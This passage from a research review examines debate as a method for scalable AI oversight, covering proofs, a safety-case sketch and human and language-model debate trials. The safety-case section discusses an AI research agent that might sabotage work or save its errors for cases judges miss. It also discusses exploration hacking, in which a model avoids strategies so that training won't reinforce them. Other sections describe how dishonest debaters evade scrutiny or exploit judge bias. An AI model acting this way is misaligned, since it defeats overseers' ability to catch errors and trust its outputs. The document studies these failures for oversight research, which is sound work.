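3. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then collects human opinions on that step and rules against Alice if the share of "yes" answers is too far from her figure.
4. If Bob doesn't object, they go on to the next step. If he never objects, the judge accepts the final result.

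In one example, Alice reviews studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Under the plan, she must leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. She excludes one and says there is a 75% chance that a person would call it flawed. If Bob objects, human raters judge whether that study is flawed, without reading the rest of the review. Alice wins if close to three quarters of them call it flawed.

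Small errors could still add up. If Alice shifted each of 1,000 probabilities by a tenth of a percentage point, no single step would look wrong, but the final answer could change completely. The theorem therefore assumes that, for some number K, if no human probability changes by more than ε, the probability of a final "yes" changes by less than Kε. The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that figure.

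The number of human opinions required grows with K² but not with the length of the calculation. Even with K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million opinions on the disputed step, because the judge has to detect an error in Alice's probability of about 1 in 600. A practical version would need to work with a much rougher estimate. The method saves human effort only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T, and for some calculations K is as large as T.

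Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe these protocols as using cross-examination, which they define to include both questioning independent copies of a debater and letting the judge read selected parts of the transcript. The protocol for fixed opinions uses only the selective reading. In the protocol for random opinions, each debater asks a copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1, and they add the two numbers and keep the fractional part. Because neither number depends on the other, one honest debater is enough to keep the draw fair. The computer-checked version of the proof gets its random numbers from an outside source instead of from copies. The protocols don't use cross-examination to catch Alice changing her story, so these theorems are no evidence about whether questioning a copy is a good remedy for ambiguity.

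The main drawback is that Alice can no longer rely on a huge argument that is never written out. In software, for example, she would have to document how and why every piece of a program works in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The theorems cover only problems where a person could, in principle, have checked the whole written argument. They also define correctness by human judgement, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people are wrong about some of the questions.

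### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate returns to breaking a claim into subclaims, but Bob no longer has to find the false one. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Bob assigns probabilities to Alice's subclaims, and Alice has to show that they are wrong.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is "yes".
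2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She also breaks the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A trusted random draw picks one combination according to Bob's probabilities, and a fixed rule determines whether the current claim would then be true. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
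5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and they repeat the process from step 2.
6. At the lowest level, a person judges the claim, and Alice gains or loses according to how Bob's probability compares with the verdict.

Alice also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer. Bob loses whatever she gains.

To see how this deals with obfuscation, suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with ten subclaims that must all be true. One is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the old rules, Bob challenges one at random and misses the false one 90% of the time. Under the new rules, he says the conclusion has a 0% chance of being true, exactly one subclaim is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 90% chance of being true. These probabilities are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from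 the check in step 4.

If Alice then picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 the nine times out of ten that it is true and loses 0.9 the one time it is false, so her average gain is zero. Her average gain is also zero if she says that 90% is too high. Bob has avoided losing without finding the flaw, just by being honest about what he doesn't know.

### Why honest arguments have to be stable

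A dishonest Bob can use the same tactic against a true conclusion. Suppose that all ten subclaims are true and Alice knows it. Bob again says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only 0.1 off on each subclaim, so Alice can gain only 0.1. If the debate moves down to a subclaim that also depends on ten parts, he can reduce his error to 0.01.

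The theorem therefore requires honest arguments to be stable. Suppose each subclaim's answer is changed from the truth with probability at most ε, and the changes can be correlated in any way. The breakdown into subclaims is ρ-stable if the answer to the main claim then changes with probability at most ρε. In the example with ten necessary subclaims, ρ is 10, because 10% doubt about each can be enough to reject the conclusion with certainty.

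Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies find a drug effective. If eight of twelve studies are favourable, Bob has to overturn two of the eight to remove the majority. If he spreads his doubt evenly over the eight, he can reject the conclusion with certainty only by giving each a 2 in 8, or 25%, chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. If Alice knows that the studies are sound, she can now gain 0.25 on any one of them.

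Stability is a matter of degree. The chance that at least one of q subclaims changes is at most qε, so every breakdown into q parts is at least q-stable. The question is how far below q an honest Alice can bring this factor.

The protocol multiplies the stakes by ρ at each level, so that what an honest Alice gains when Bob's false probability finally meets the truth outweighs anything she lost earlier. For a debate of depth d, the theorem has two parts. An Alice who answers correctly, knows the answers to all her subclaims and has a ρ-stable argument can expect a payoff of at least

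1/ρ^(d+1).

For any strategy Alice might use, there is also a Bob who keeps her average payoff to at most

(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where a smaller η requires a more powerful Bob. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest Alice can expect at least 1/256. If she is right only half the time, Bob can keep her to 1/512 plus η. This second part doesn't require stability, so Alice can't profit from switching to an unstable argument.

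Training needs fewer debates when ρ is smaller. If Bob challenged subclaims at random and each claim had twelve parts, he would need about 12³ = 1,728 debates to catch a flaw three levels down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that their protocol gives a useful signal after a number of debates proportional to ρ^d, which is 64 in this example.

The amount of computing power Bob needs is less reassuring. The bound on the size of his strategy contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims, because he has to handle every combination of true and false subclaims. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and 2^36, or about 69 billion, for twelve. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat q as a small constant, but it would have to be very small for Bob's effort to be "comparable" to Alice's in practice. Alice could arrange the twelve studies in smaller groups, but each level this adds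 divides her guaranteed payoff by ρ.

The proof also doesn't show how to find Bob's strategy in practice. It begins with equal probabilities for every combination and corrects them whenever one of Alice's possible strategies could tell them apart from the truth. After a limited number of corrections, none of her strategies can do so by more than a small margin, which shows that a suitable strategy for Bob exists. But each correction uses the true answers, which nobody has, so training would have to find Bob's strategy another way.

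The proof constructs Bob's strategy against a fixed strategy for Alice, so its guarantee applies when Alice commits first and Bob then finds his best reply. Game theorists call the stable outcome of such a game a Stackelberg equilibrium. In practice, this probably means giving Bob time to adapt to each version of Alice.

### What stability rules out

Mathematical proofs are the clearest example of arguments that prover-estimator debate handles poorly. One false lemma can invalidate a proof, so Bob can undermine the proof by casting a little doubt on every lemma. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking mathematical subclaims with a formal proof checker and keeping prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. For software, they imagine that Alice would supply enough tests for the program to look sound even if any one test proved unreliable. It's unclear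 how many real questions can be divided this way. A scientific conclusion might rest on twelve experiments that all used the same calibration, so one calibration error could invalidate all twelve.

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary of the paper's first version, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) tied stability to having enough independent evidence and asked whether a human judge could tell if three pieces of evidence for a claim were independent. The paper's first version had an error in its main theorem. It defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the ones before it, whereas the corrected version, revised in July 2026, uses each subclaim's overall probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who later joined as co-authors, found and fixed the error.

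Barnes replied to Brown-Cohen and Irving that the formal work impressed her, but that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She had always seen the problem as distinguishing long honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A judge can avoid being fooled by rejecting both, and the protocol does roughly this for unstable arguments. In her view, the protocol doesn't solve the examples that first led her to describe the problem. Irving agreed. The 2026 correction doesn't answer her objection, because an honest Alice still loses on average if all the arguments she can find are unstable.

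Barnes saw two remaining reasons for hope. The first was that obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice. They might be hard to construct, and she now thought her own recipe might fail under fairly weak assumptions about what debaters know. Or honest debaters might usually be able to find a compact, stable argument, though she thought exceptions were easy to find, such as machine translation learned without translated examples. The second was that a better protocol might detect whether the debaters could have found a flaw. A mathematician can often see quickly that a proposed lemma is false, but nobody can quickly see which range of numbers contains a factor of N. A protocol that could tell these cases apart would let judges trust some long, delicate arguments.

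A reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the method needs some guarantee that "B knows what A knows". The theorem provides this guarantee by letting Bob's strategy consult the same functions that Alice uses. Developers could use similar language models for the two debaters and let Bob see Alice's context or reasoning. If Alice is a stronger model, the guarantee fails.

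Bob can't make counterarguments or question a copy of Alice in this protocol, so she can again change a word's meaning from one subclaim to the next.

### From a theorem to a trained system

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) works out what such an argument would need for a system trained through debate. The imagined system does AI research inside a company, where it might sabotage the work by producing false results. One copy advises developers. Another works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. The safety case has four main claims.

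| Claim | Proposed support | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training has found near-optimal play | A proof that efficient strategies exist, and signs that further training brings little improvement | Models may avoid trying some winning strategies |
| Near-optimal play gives mostly correct answers | A debate theorem and tests of human judges | Unstable arguments, ambiguity and systematic human error |
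| The error rate stays low in use | Continued debate training on the system's answers and actions | Retraining comes too late if one error is disastrous |
| A low error rate is tolerable | Isolation, resets and a limited range of tasks | The system may save its errors for cases that judges can't catch |

The theorem about prover-estimator debate mainly addresses the second claim. It supports the first only by showing that good strategies exist. Training could get stuck on a worse strategy. It could also fail because of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, Bob might never use a strong counterargument that he would rather people didn't know about. Buhl and colleagues suggest tests such as holding Alice fixed and training Bob further to see whether her reward falls, but they say nobody yet knows how to get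 robust guarantees against this.

They also assume that a complete debate, with every branch explored and judged, would give the right answer. Some knowledge may not fit into a debate like this. For example, a researcher's sense of which experiment is worth running may come from long experience and be hard to defend as a chain of deductions.

Human error is probably the more serious problem. Random mistakes should average out over training, but systematic ones won't. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving, Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people always rated claims with a negative tone as improbable. Alice chooses the subclaims, so she could phrase them to make the human verdicts inconsistent. Bob would then have to disagree with the judge or contradict himself, and he would lose either way. Irving accepted that systematic bias could break the method even before considering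 training.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) account for the checker's mistakes in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, although they study a single adviser with no opponent. A person checks parts of a claim, rejects it after any failed check, and accepts it after enough successes. Suppose that a conference schedule has to meet 100 requirements and breaks one of them. A random check finds the conflict 1% of the time, so a person who never makes mistakes needs 299 checks for a 95% chance of catching it. But if the person wrongly fails 1% of the requirements that are met, a perfect schedule would pass all 299 checks only about 5% of the time. Extra checking therefore makes a fallible person more likely to reject a correct claim, a problem that proofs with a perfect judge leave out. A critic who can say where to look would make most of the checks unnecessary, but an obfuscated argument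 prevents the critic from locating the flaw.

The last two claims in the safety case depend on the setting more than on debate. Developers would keep running debates on the system's answers and actions while it was in use, and would retrain it regularly. They would accept a final paper only if it passed several separate debates. Repeating debates helps with random errors, but a bias that misleads the judge once may do so every time. The approach also works only where a small number of bad actions wouldn't cause serious harm. If a single action could be catastrophic, developers would need assurance that the system behaves as well in use as in training, which the sketch doesn't provide. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could currently make a strong safety argument on this basis.

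*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the wider literature on alignment safety cases for borrowing the term from safety-critical industries without following their practice. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to identify and reduce hazards, whereas AI researchers have tended to use one to justify a finished system. The criticism is only partly fair to the debate sketch, which specifies the training method and the conditions of use before anyone has built the system. But the sketch starts from one threat, sabotage by the research agent, and a full hazard analysis would have to cover others.

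## Trials with human debaters

The proofs assume that an honest debater can force the argument down to the step where the opponent is wrong. When a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in 2019, dishonest debaters often avoided being forced to that step. Researchers at New York University later ran larger trials with questions about short stories. Debate made no difference to the judges in 2022, but it helped them in 2023 under rather different conditions.

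### Physics puzzles at OpenAI

The OpenAI team that later proposed cross-examination took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that require little mathematics but a careful understanding of physical concepts. A typical problem involves floating ice with an air bubble in it. One debater defended the right answer and stayed honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse answer. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most 10 minutes on the debate.

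The team originally planned a more conventional experiment, in which debaters would alternate statements of up to 350 characters and many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, would judge the transcripts. The team would compare these judges' accuracy with that of people who had read nothing, or only a single explanation that might be right or wrong. But the workers tended to rush. When the team switched to better judges who could talk to the debaters, the debates still didn't work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour.

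The team set a high target of 90% because honesty in theory has a systematic advantage, and a small statistical edge over a baseline would not have shown one. This target was also much quicker to check, so the team could revise the rules often.

Dishonest debaters escaped scrutiny in the free-text debates by ignoring questions or claiming that a question was too vague to answer. One pretended not to understand in order to stall, then asked a new question to take control of the discussion. Judges struggled to keep track of which objections still needed an answer. Both sides often just repeated the most compelling part of their case in slightly different words, and did little of the zooming in on details that debate depends on.

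A subtler tactic was to impose a misleading framework. The dishonest debater would break the problem down in the wrong way, then make claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer within that breakdown, so the honest debater had no false claim to find. The team noticed that the honest debater did worse when they could only attack the other side's account than when they could present a positive case. Contradicting a bad argument apparently worked poorly if the judge had already accepted its framework.

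Some of the questions were also flawed. One was about the odd behaviour of slinkies, and although videos show what happens, none of the debaters could find a compelling explanation of why. Several others seemed fine until someone tried to write the dishonest argument and realised that there was a reasonable case for a different answer.

### Rules for pinning down a debater

The team responded with a more structured debate.

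1. Both debaters write an answer and supporting claims at the same time.
2. Each reads the other's case, and both then write objections, again at the same time.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to their own case.
4. One challenged objection, together with the claim it attacks, becomes the subject of the next round.
5. When the debate reaches a depth limit or no challenged objection remains, the judge decides who won the final round. Earlier rounds serve only as context.

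Both sides open with their own case, so neither can impose a framework before the other has spoken. Written objections make points harder to ignore. The dispute about primes up to 10 comes from the team's example of these rules, which starts with a disagreement over whether there are 8 or 9 primes up to 20. After two rounds of narrowing, the judge only has to count the primes between 5 and 10.

To make the test harder, the team let the dishonest debater choose which disputed claim to pursue. A single shaky claim or mistaken objection from the honest debater could therefore decide the whole debate. The team later also let debaters argue about which answer was better given everything in the current round, so the honest debater could attack a misleading breakdown even if every claim in it was true.

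Under the stricter rules, debaters turned to ambiguity, so the team introduced cross-examination. Debaters then turned to arguments too long or confusing for either side to follow. One researcher, playing both sides, encountered such an argument in a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one jet would go farther. She was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the flaw. She also had a simpler counterargument about perpetual motion, which a judge might well have found more convincing, but the rules were supposed to spare judges from weighing two whole arguments.

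The team's write-up gives no systematic accuracy figures for the final rules. The researchers thought cross-examination seemed to help in several examples, but they were mostly testing the rules among themselves. The failures they recorded are better evidence than the successes, because one dishonest strategy that wins reliably is enough to show that a set of rules doesn't work, and a handful of good debates can't rule out such a strategy.

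### One and two rounds about a story

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues ran a larger and more controlled test (*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, 2022). They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Fourteen experienced freelance writers read the passages and wrote arguments of up to 500 characters, each with one to three verbatim quotations. For each question, one argument defended the right answer and another defended a tempting wrong one. When a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned a bonus of 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend. The released collection has 2,944 arguments, or 1,472 opposed pairs.

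The 194 judges came from Mechanical Turk and had 90 seconds per question, during which all of them could look through the whole passage. Parrish and colleagues varied what else the judges saw. They reported accuracy for three groups of questions, which differed in how the researchers had picked the wrong answer.

| What the judge saw | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Passage only | 62.5% | 70.2% |
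| Passage and both sides' quotations | 72.3% | 74.0% |
| Passage, quotations and arguments | 67.7% | 71.7% |

The quotations helped judges, but adding the arguments brought no further benefit. Judges who had the arguments took a median of 57 seconds, only three seconds longer than judges with the quotations alone, so many probably skimmed the arguments. In a later survey of 91 judges, 21 reported ignoring the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. Those who read them were no more accurate. Judges also favoured longer arguments, by about 1.2 percentage points for every ten extra words, although the arguments for right answers were no longer than those for wrong ones.

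Because the writers worked independently, the two arguments on a question never addressed each other. Parrish and colleagues suspected that this was the problem, and that judges needed someone to point out the flaws in a misleading argument. They tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up that reused some of the same questions and arguments. They hired ten professional writers to rebut the existing arguments, with explicit instructions to respond to the opposing argument and not just make a fresh case. To improve the judging, they recruited 32 freelancers, kept the 16 who did best in a pilot, and allowed up to five minutes for each decision.

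One question was about the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some people. The right answer is that the ship wants to deliver them to its masters unharmed. The wrong answer adds that these masters are bounty hunters. The writer defending it argued that bounty hunters typically want captives in good condition. The writer of the rebuttal pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quoted the ship's assurance that its masters "merely wish to question and examine" the passengers. This is what a rebuttal should do, because it answers an inference with a line the judge can check.

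Each judge gave a verdict after the opening arguments and another after the rebuttals. Judges in the comparison condition saw the same quotations at both stages but no arguments.

| What the judge saw | Verdict | Before rebuttals | After rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage and quotations | Correct | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Passage and quotations | Incorrect | 17.1% | 17.5% |
| Passage, quotations and arguments | Correct | 72.8% | 72.2% |
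| Passage, quotations and arguments | Incorrect | 20.4% | 20.7% |

In the remaining cases the judges abstained. Parrish and colleagues then changed the payments so that abstaining paid better unless a judge was at least 75% sure. Under this scheme, correct verdicts rose from 60.6% to 64.7% after the rebuttals, and from 63.3% to 66.7% among judges who got only the extra quotations. That leaves a gain of 0.7 percentage points for the rebuttals themselves. Neither the arguments nor the second round had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

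Poor writing doesn't seem to explain why the rebuttals made no difference. The researchers rated a sample of arguments and rebuttals for quality, and the averages for both were above 7 out of 10 on each side. They also judged that 90% of the rebuttals for right answers, and 85% of those for wrong answers, clearly responded to the opposing argument.

The judges may not have needed the rebuttals. In the pilot, the better judges spent a median of about two minutes on their final decision, when they could see the passage. Many judges said they relied on the quotations, more to rule out an answer than to confirm one. The questions may also have been a poor fit for rebuttals. Some had one clearly false answer, but others were about interpretation, such as a story's mood, where both answers were partly defensible and there was no definite mistake for a rebuttal to expose.

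### Debates that last until the judge is satisfied

Michael and colleagues used QuALITY stories too, but hid the story from the judge and let the judge decide when to stop. Between February and August 2023, they collected 154 debates and 96 consultancies with human experts. The 19 participants served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, and six were members of the research team.

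The debaters wrote their openings simultaneously and then took turns. After each round, the judge could ask questions, request particular quotations and tell the debaters what they still needed to prove. The judge also updated the probability of each answer and decided whether the debate should continue. In pilots without this interaction, debaters kept repeating points because they couldn't tell what the judge had accepted. They also tended to stop too early, since the honest debater overestimated how clear their case was.

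Participants competed on a leaderboard. The judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability the judge gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Leaving aside the charge for extra rounds, a judge who stopped at 90% confidence scored about −0.15 if right and −3.3 if wrong. Answering 50–50 immediately scored −1. This rewards judges for reporting their real uncertainty and for continuing only when they expect to learn something.

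Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0, and used 61% as much quoted text. Michael and colleagues estimated that perfect judging would reach only about 92.5%, because some questions were arguable or had the wrong answer marked as correct.

The ten-point gap is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly zero to 21 points. Michael and colleagues didn't introduce consultancy until June, when the participants had plenty of practice with debates but little with consultancies. That could have exaggerated debate's advantage, although the judges' greater general experience by then would have reduced it. The gap remained barely significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between judges.

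An accuracy of 84% would still have been a failure by the OpenAI team's standard. Judges' scores in debates averaged −0.89, only a little better than the −1 they would have scored by answering 50–50 at the start. The scoring rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and when judges in human debates were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time.

### The same question with and without an opponent

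Michael and colleagues published several transcripts chosen for their interest, so these illustrate how debate can help but not how often it does. One question was why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to some Cubans. The right answer was that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats, and the wrong one was that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

The dishonest debater had a strong quotation in which Pashkov tells the Cubans that his side favours any disturbance close to the United States. The honest debater's opening quoted the arrested Cubans' claim that a "fat little Russian" had framed them, but the judge still thought the wrong answer was 70% likely. In the next two rounds, the honest debater showed that this description fitted Pashkov and quoted a passage in which he plants the Cubans' ammunition invoice in a stolen car. The dishonest debater never contested this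 evidence. After three rounds, the judge was 99% sure of the right answer and cited the lack of a reply as one reason.

In the consultancy, a single adviser defended the wrong answer with the same quotation. The judge was suspicious and asked what evidence a debater for the other answer would use. The adviser mentioned that the Cubans had been arrested with weapons but left out that Pashkov had framed them. The judge then asked for a plot summary and the story's opening and closing lines. After eleven statements from the adviser, the judge ended 60% confident in the wrong answer and said the adviser might still be hiding evidence.

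Here the judge asked the right question, but only an opponent would have had a reason to answer it fully. In another consultancy, a persistent judge reached the right answer without an opponent by extracting enough quotations over many rounds, but Michael and colleagues describe this as atypical. Human advisers defending wrong answers deceived the judge 40% of the time.

### Where the judges went wrong

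Michael and colleagues also labelled the causes of every wrong verdict, and one verdict could have several causes. There were only about 24 wrong verdicts in debates and 25 in consultancies, so the percentages for each cause are based on very few cases.

| Cause | Share of wrong debate verdicts | Share of wrong consultancy verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater or adviser didn't present important evidence | 46% | 20% |
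| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest side played to the judge's mistaken intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| A debater didn't respond to the other | 21% | Not applicable |
| Judge couldn't extract key evidence from a dishonest adviser | Not applicable | 52% |

Several of these errors stem from a missing rebuttal. In one debate, about whether a character named Robert feels anything about killing a man named Peter, the honest debater quoted a line about a tear running down Robert's cheek. The dishonest debater quoted Robert calling himself a being of logic. The judge found the honest case weak, guessed that another round would add little, and stopped at 70% for the wrong answer before either debater had replied to the other. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round after the openings, and after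 the judge switches to favouring a different answer.

Even skilled debaters contradicted each other less than the theory of debate suggests. Judges gave the human debaters an average of 2.5 on a scale from 1 (no clash) to 5 (every argument addressed).

Judges were also more forgiving of lies than the original proposal required. Michael and colleagues didn't tell them to rule automatically against anyone caught lying, because an honest debater might have misread the story. Judges usually punished obvious lies anyway. This contributed to about two of the wrong debate verdicts, in which the honest debater had said something false and the opponent had exposed it. At least one debater on the honest side lied on purpose, thinking it would help.

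### Why the results differ

| | OpenAI, free-text debates | Parrish and colleagues, one round | Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the source | No source text | Whole passage for 90 seconds | Whole passage for up to 5 minutes | Quotations only |
| Rebuttals | Unstructured | None | One per side | Until the judge stops |
| Judge can ask questions | Yes, in later trials | No | No | Yes |
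| Standard for success | Over 90% correct | Judge with quotations but no arguments | Judge with quotations but no arguments | Single adviser, wrong half the time |
| Result | Missed | No gain | No gain | 10-point gain |

Debate helped in 2023 and not in 2022 because the 2023 judges could see only the parts of the passage that the debaters quoted. When a debater quoted selectively, only the opponent could supply the missing lines. The 2022 judges could look for those lines themselves, and in the one-round version they could click on a quotation to go to the right place in the passage. Verified quotations can't explain the different results, because the judges had them in both years.

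The judge's freedom to ask questions may have helped, but it isn't sufficient, since OpenAI's judges could also question the debaters and the dishonest debaters evaded their questions. Questions are more effective in a debate about a story, because the judge can demand the passage that supports a claim and draw conclusions from a refusal. An argument about displacement or air pressure has no equivalent text to quote. Having a text to quote probably also helps explain why Michael and colleagues saw little sign of obfuscated arguments.

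The number of rounds may explain less than it seems to, because an average of 2.7 isn't much more than two. Michael and colleagues put more weight on the debate having no fixed end. Their debaters always had to expect another reply, so a lie that sounded good in one round could count against them in the next. In the two-round study, the people who wrote the opening arguments never had to defend them, and nobody could answer the rebuttals.

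Debater skill may have contributed to the 2023 result, which Kenton and colleagues describe as a success with strong human debaters. But skill may not fully explain it, since the 2022 arguments scored well for quality, and the competitive debaters of 2023 still overlooked important evidence in nearly half of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict. No study gave skilled and unskilled people the same rules and judges. When Michael and colleagues replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, they found no significant difference between debate (78%) and consultancy (80%), but this doesn't isolate the effect of skill because a language model also differs from a debate student in other ways.

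The studies also compared debate with different baselines. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the best quotations from both sides. Opposed writers had chosen those quotations, so the baseline already included much of what an opponent contributes. Michael and colleagues tested whether two opposed experts help a judge more than a single expert who may be lying. Both results could be right, because an opponent may help mainly by showing the judge evidence that a dishonest adviser would leave out, while direct attacks on the other side's reasoning may add little.

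None of these trials included double consultancy, which would have tested this by giving the judge quotations from both sides without rebuttals. The trials also provide little evidence about judges who start with firm opinions, since nearly all the judges in the 2023 study began close to 50–50. Carro and colleagues have since measured people's beliefs before they judged debates between AI systems.

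## Tests of whether rebuttals between language models help the judge

Language models make it much easier to find out which part of a debate helps the judge. An experimenter can run the same debate with and without replies, show both versions to the same judge, and repeat this for hundreds of questions. In these tests, researchers prompted general-purpose models to argue a side but didn't train them to debate, so the results show how replies affect the judge when the debaters are untrained.

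### Persuasive debaters and checked quotations

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, repeated the hidden-story experiment with language models as debaters. They took difficult questions from QuALITY, gave one debater the right answer to defend and the other the most tempting wrong one, and let only the debaters read the story. In each of three rounds, both debaters wrote up to 150 words without seeing the other's statement for that round. A consultant could write 300 words per round, so the judge read at most 900 words in either format.

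A program checked every quotation against the story, marking exact matches as verified and everything else as unverified. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations. This stops debaters from inventing lines, but they can still quote selectively.

| Judge | Answering alone | With a consultant | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

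The consultant defended the right answer once and the wrong answer once for every question, so a judge who always believed the consultant would have scored 50%. The model judge scored only slightly higher, while a model judge that could see the story scored 92.5%. Human judges did better than model judges under every protocol. Carro and colleagues have since compared how people and models revise their judgments after a debate.

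The ten-point advantage of debate for human judges is about what Michael and colleagues found with human debaters. It is more surprising with model debaters, because Michael and colleagues found no significant difference when GPT-4 debated. Khan and colleagues may have found an advantage because their debaters were more persuasive. For each turn, their model wrote 16 candidate arguments, and another model that hadn't read the story picked the most convincing one.

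One study measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A debater rated 100 points above its opponent should win about 64% of the time. In a tournament of 20 debaters, models earned higher ratings when they defended right answers, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. More persuasive debaters therefore made the judge more accurate, but more persuasive consultants, which argue without an opponent, made it less accurate because the ones defending wrong answers improved the most.

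This is good evidence that having an opponent helps, but it doesn't show that the opponent's replies matter. Two opposed debaters would bring quotations from both sides even if they never answered each other. Khan and colleagues also varied the number of rounds and tested an interactive version in which the judge could comment or ask questions after each round. Kenton and colleagues report that neither additional rounds nor the judge's questions improved accuracy.

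### More kinds of question, fewer rounds

Kenton and colleagues extended the test to nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. Five used text questions on subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, with nothing hidden from the judge, and one used images that everyone could see. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of different strengths judged.

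Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. The comparison with a judge answering alone was less favourable.

| Judge, from weakest to strongest | Debate against judging alone, article hidden | Debate against judging alone, text questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro (roughly equal) | Better | Better for GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), no significant difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro |
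| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged copies of itself, so the debaters had no knowledge it lacked. The two middle judges are therefore the best test of weak oversight, and debate gave them little or no benefit when nothing was hidden from them. On the tasks with articles, every judge did best by reading the article directly.

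Cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference. Debaters wrote simultaneously in the main experiments, so in a single round each knows which answer the opponent must defend but can't see the argument for it. They can attack the answer in general terms, but they can't expose a misleading quotation or a bad inference. The experiments could have missed a small benefit from replies, but probably not a large one. Kenton and colleagues call the result "a mildly negative sign" for debate, and suggest that trained debaters might learn to use later rounds better.

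An opponent helped judges more when the debater could choose which answer to defend. Judges caught a wrong choice far more often with an opponent than with a consultant alone, though the opponent made them slightly less accurate when the debater had chosen the right answer. Objections apparently lower the judge's trust in both cases, but more when they are sound.

### The last word

When debaters take turns, the second speaker always has the last word. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between this format and simultaneous turns. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, found a strong bias towards the second speaker in debates about moral dilemmas and contested opinions, judged by Claude 3.5 Haiku. The second speaker won significantly more than half of the 290 sequential debates in five of the six model pairings.

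The two findings are compatible. Kenton and colleagues measured accuracy, with the right answer randomly placed first or second. A judge who favours the second speaker will make extra mistakes when that speaker is wrong and avoid some when that speaker is right, so much of the effect on accuracy cancels out. Carro and colleagues counted wins instead, because they used questions of opinion, which have no agreed answer. Their judge may also have had less basis for a decision for the same reason.

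The replies may not have caused the bias. Language models often favor the answer in a particular position, first or second, regardless of content. In a simultaneous debate, an experimenter can swap the two sides' statements and ask for another verdict, as Khan and colleagues did for every debate. Swapping doesn't work for a sequential debate, because the second speaker's statements would then answer arguments the judge hadn't yet read. Carro and colleagues' result could therefore reflect an advantage from having the last word, a preference for the second position, or both.

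### Arguing against one's own beliefs

Khan and colleagues assigned each debater an answer, as did Kenton and colleagues in their main experiments. Their results therefore don't show whether right answers win because they are right or because the debater would have given them anyway. Carro and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations by using questions without a right answer. They asked four models 300 questions five times each, then reworded the questions and asked again, treating a stable answer as the model's belief. They kept the 145 questions on which no model changed its answer after the rewording.

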